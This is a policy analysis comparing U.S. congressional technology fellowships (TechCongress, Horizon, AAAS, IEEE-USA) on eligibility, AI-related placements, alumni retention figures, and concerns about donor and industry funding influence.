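Unlike IEEE-USA, TechCongress and Horizon do not require membership in a professional society. Formal qualifications also matter less. TechCongress accepts a technical bachelor's degree or graduation from a coding bootcamp and does not insist on formal technical training, but it expects applicants to have built or analyzed technology, or put technology policy into practice. New graduates with only a bachelor's degree and no work experience are not eligible. TechCongress applicants must be U.S. citizens or qualify for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which protects some people who came to the United States as children.

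Horizon says it values attitude, ability and knowledge above formal credentials. According to Binghamton University, applicants can show expertise through coursework, jobs, research, policy writing or serious independent study, and past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors. The paid work test gives selectors some evidence that doesn't depend on where a person studied. Credentials still matter somewhat, since a PhD can qualify an applicant for the middle level without three years of work.

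The looser rules suit AI better than they would suit many of the sciences the societies represent, because someone can become good at machine learning at a company or by building things at home. Requiring a doctorate would exclude many such people. But selectors then have to judge applicants' knowledge themselves, whereas a university has already assessed much of what a chemist or geologist knows.

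## Where the approaches part: AI work, retention and outside money

### AI work

Nine of the 15 fellows in the 2026 TechCongress class work at least partly on AI, according to TechCongress's short descriptions of their placements. Nate Owens works on AI and national security for Senator Eric Schmitt. Yalini Prabhakaran works on AI, antitrust and surveillance for the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, and Jeremy Yu on AI and energy, including data centers, for Representative Julie Fedorchak.

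The count depends on how TechCongress worded the descriptions. Alexander Koch is not among the nine, although he works on semiconductors and export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and advanced chips are central to AI policy. Evan Straka is among the nine, but part of his job is to help Senator Mark Warner's staff use AI in their own research.

Even a perfect count of what offices assigned would show little about what the fellows changed. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) asked ten early TechCongress fellows which methods they had used. Seven had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings and only two had worked on bills. One fellow phoned other offices and sometimes talked them out of technology proposals the fellow considered misguided. Stopping a bad proposal may matter more than drafting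 a bill that never gets a vote, but it would not appear in a list of assignments.

The total size of a general program is an even worse guide to its contribution on AI. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that AAAS added its six AI fellows to more than 270 other scientists and engineers in 2023. The AI cohort was therefore about 2 percent of the program, and about 4 percent in the smaller class of 2025–26. Six probably understates AAAS's contribution, since some of its agency fellows also work on AI and fellows from other fields may take it up in congressional offices. Nobody seems to have counted them. IEEE-USA's two fellows in 2025–26 could not have added much even if both had worked only on AI.

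Horizon's total also overstates how much its fellows work on AI. In 2023 Senator Todd Young's office had a Horizon fellow who specialized in biosecurity and, according to the office, had little to do with AI policy. The AI fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research that includes some AI provisions. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that applicants who care only about AI are "a red flag".

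There is a little evidence on whether technologists do better in Congress than other scientists. One supervisor told Shorr that AAAS fellows had trouble moving beyond their research specialty and knew less about how government works than TechCongress fellows did. That is a single opinion, and Shorr was working for TechCongress. A TechCongress fellow with policy experience said being an activist had helped more than being an engineer. Another worried about overconfidence on technical subjects outside his own field, a risk for any specialist in an office that expects one person to cover all of technology.

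### What former fellows do next

The programs want different things from their former fellows, and their figures reflect this. Horizon's call for applicants, posted on the job site PCDN, gives the highest retention rate. TechCongress counts permanent jobs in Congress in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) but uses the wider category of the public sector on its *About Us* page. AAAS reports what its alumni do and value but gives no retention rate. The table also includes the U.S. Digital Corps, a government-run program for early-career technologists in federal agencies.

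| Program | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 90% of alumni | Full-time jobs in policy or government |
| TechCongress | Over two-thirds of fellows | Staying in the public sector |
| TechCongress | 35 of 130 fellows (27%) | Full-time staff jobs in Congress |
| AAAS | 76% of alumni | Continuing to advocate for a specific policy |
| IEEE-USA | "A few", with no rate | Permanent posts in Congress or agencies |
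| U.S. Digital Corps | 87% of one graduating class | Full-time government jobs |

IEEE-USA says that fellows from universities mostly go back to them and use the experience in their teaching. Some mid-career engineers return to their company, occasionally to its Washington office, and others change employers. Among the few who stayed in government, one served for several years as staff director of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. Another joined the staff of a House Armed Services subcommittee and later moved to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A State Department fellow had a permanent job offer before the year was over.

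IEEE-USA set out to teach engineers how policy is made, so it succeeds even when a professor returns to their university after a year, which Horizon would count as a loss. That few of its fellows take permanent posts is therefore poor evidence that the fellowship fails, though it does mean that the program adds little to the government's long-term supply of AI expertise.

Horizon's figure is hard to compare with TechCongress's because "policy" is so broad. Horizon would presumably count a fellow who left a Senate office for a think tank as retained. TechCongress's 27 percent is based on a much stricter measure, and the jobs it counts are often relevant to AI. Connor Sandagata, a 2025 fellow, now covers AI, export controls and data center permits for Senator Cynthia Lummis. Ilona Bodnar advises the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity.

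None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without a fellowship. Horizon picks people who are likely to stay. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the program has to select for people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. A group chosen that way would probably have a high retention rate even if the fellowship had no effect on their careers.

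Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* addresses this question more directly than the programs do. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, who all felt Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service and planned to continue. This is some evidence of an effect, but people tend to speak well of a program that paid them and found them a job, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors. It also thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Every fellow who had finished by the time of the report had stayed in policy or public service, so the later figure of "more than 90%" suggests a few have since left.

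Founders Pledge also reports that less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs enter government. This is a poor baseline for Horizon's 90 percent because most of those graduates never applied for a policy job. A fairer comparison would track applicants who nearly won a place. AAAS alone turned down more than 220 candidates for its 2025–26 AI cohort, so there are enough people to track. None of the programs appears to have published such a study.

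No independent evaluation of the careers of AAAS or TechCongress alumni appears to exist. Shorr evaluated TechCongress early, when only two of its fellows had become permanent staff. He designed the evaluation with Moore and wrote that it did not probe for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 AAAS fellows at the agency between 2018 and 2022 and concludes that they gave their offices "exceptional support". The contractor that employed the fellows produced the report, using site visits, surveys and reviews by the fellows and their supervisors. These methods are reasonable for running a program but provide weak evidence of whether it works.

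The U.S. Digital Corps's 87 percent retention rate suggests that high retention doesn't depend on an outside sponsor. The rate is close to Horizon's and counts only government jobs, but it covers one class and leaves out anyone who quit before graduating.

### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

High retention looks less attractive to people who distrust a program's donors. In late 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of what became the Horizon Fellowship. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon fellows were working for all three of the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal,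 who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI.

Critics objected that a donor with strong views was paying staff in the offices that would write the rules. Open Philanthropy had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It had also given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would distract Congress from harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

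The host offices replied that they made their own decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Zwetsloot said Horizon doesn't pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that the rules would favor big AI companies, saying they would impose costs on those companies but not on smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

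Close supervision is a good answer to the charge that a donor gives fellows orders, but a weaker one to the worry about selection, because a fellow who already shares the donor's concerns doesn't need orders. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Shared interests may have helped some early applicants, but the document does not show that Horizon required them.

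David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. This seems the easiest criticism to act on. The Senate already requires supervisors to report who pays a fellow, but a supervisor who lists Horizon does not have to list its donors.

### Export controls

In 2025 the Washington Examiner made a similar argument about limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members worry about dangerous AI. One Horizon fellow had supported export controls work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched the controls at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced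 the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying the best chips.

Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host organizations determine fellows' work. A person close to the institute said fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls, and some have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing burdensome regulation. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill.

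The evidence for donor influence here is weak. Almost anyone at the Bureau of Industry and Security would deal with export controls. TechCongress, which has different main funders, also has a 2026 fellow working on them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which hired a 2025 TechCongress fellow for similar work. The committee's responsibilities are enough to explain why these fellows work on export controls, but they don't show whether a fellow changed the committee's position.

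### Technology companies and the AAAS cohort

The companies that helped fund AAAS's first AI cohort had a more direct financial interest. Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the cohort's money while Congress was considering whether to regulate AI. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the cohort to AAAS's chief executive over dinner. He then asked friends at the companies for money. Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

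AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, and the four companies that commented said the same. Mundie said that he had acted on his own and that good policy requires advice from people who build the technology. The Senate Banking Committee, which hosted one of the six fellows, said its chair, Sherrod Brown, would always stand up to special interests.

These safeguards make it hard for a company to plant a loyal employee in an office. But AAAS rarely ran fellowships on a single issue, and it created this one after someone with close ties to the industry proposed it and raised the money. Industry money therefore influenced which subject got extra staff. Bordelon identified no bill that the fellows had changed to suit a funder, though the cohort had only just started work.

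### Who pays now

Horizon has more donors than it did in 2022, but it still depends heavily on one family. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, about 39 percent of that total. Other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy individuals who can be hard to identify. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. The filings appear with a delay, so the funders' shares may have changed since 2024.

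TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It says it takes no money from companies and that no funder provides more than a quarter of its budget. Its first backer, though, was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* page lists two grants of $450,000, one in 2023 and one in 2026, each for three years or more. The Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation* page lists $615,000 for the year to September 2024. To keep that grant under the limit, TechCongress would have needed a budget of about $2.5 million, which is plausible for a program of its size.

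The specialist programs and AAAS also have financial ties. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists both TechCongress and AAAS among Horizon's grant recipients. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 towards the 2023 AI cohort, so a critic of Open Philanthropy could also object to some of that cohort's funding.

AAAS's wider fellowship gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. USAID paid its fellows' stipends and travel through its contractor. Outside influence is much less of a concern when the host pays. None of the five technology companies gave money to the wider program in 2023. AAAS does not appear to have said who has paid for its later AI cohorts.

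IEEE-USA's money comes from members and donors, and with nearly 190,000 US members in 2017 it did not depend on any one of them.

### IEEE-USA's own interests

Unlike Horizon and TechCongress, IEEE-USA openly lobbies on technology policy. In December 2021 it wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in support of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies assess the effects of their automated decision systems. A few months later it advised the White House on the national plan for AI research. In 2017 its staff recommended wording for a House bill on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. The bill included that wording, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

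By Stretton's standard, an IEEE-USA fellow should not work on AI, privacy or skilled immigration. A grid policy fellow would also have trouble meeting it, since many IEEE members earn their living from the power industry. Applied strictly, the standard would keep engineers away from most of the subjects Congress wants their help with.

IEEE-USA's main protections are its ethics policy and its distance from serving fellows. It relied on this distance in November 2017, when it answered an article on the conservative site RedState about the fellowship and Ron Hira, a former volunteer leader who had worked on immigration reform. The statement (IEEE-USA, 2017) denies that IEEE-USA is a union or "quasi-union" and says that Hira's leadership role ended in 2006. It doesn't set out the article's allegations, but RedState had probably suggested that IEEE-USA was using the fellowship to promote its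 views on immigration.

Two days later IEEE-USA publicly criticized the H-1B bill for letting some companies continue to replace American workers. Its denial may well be accurate, but it was lobbying on the issue at the time, and the public has only its word that it kept the two activities separate. It also encourages former fellows to join its policy committees, but does not require them to. An office that hosts an IEEE-USA fellow can at least look up the society's positions and take them into account. That is harder to do with a donor who gives through another organization.

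### The argument for permanent staff

Some critics of outside money agree with the founders of TechCongress and Horizon that the government should employ its own experts. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need their own experts partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds TechCongress, says the program will have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it.

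Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up the knowledge it needs. Permanent staff would also avoid the concern about outside funding, because the public would pay their salaries, though the prospect of jobs in industry could still influence them.

One argument for fellowships is that without them, congressional offices may turn to industry for technical help. When Moore worked in Congress and needed help with a cybersecurity bill, he ended up asking a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, considers fellowships a useful stopgap if Congress won't pay for permanent experts. An aide to Senator Wyden said that more money for staff would reduce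 the need for fellows.

Free help could make it easier for Congress to put off that spending. TechCongress hopes instead that offices will see what a technologist can do and create a permanent job. The 35 fellows who became staff are the best evidence that this sometimes works. But Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could, and he blamed tight staff budgets. If two-thirds of all 130 fellows wanted to stay, about 50 left because Congress had no job for them.
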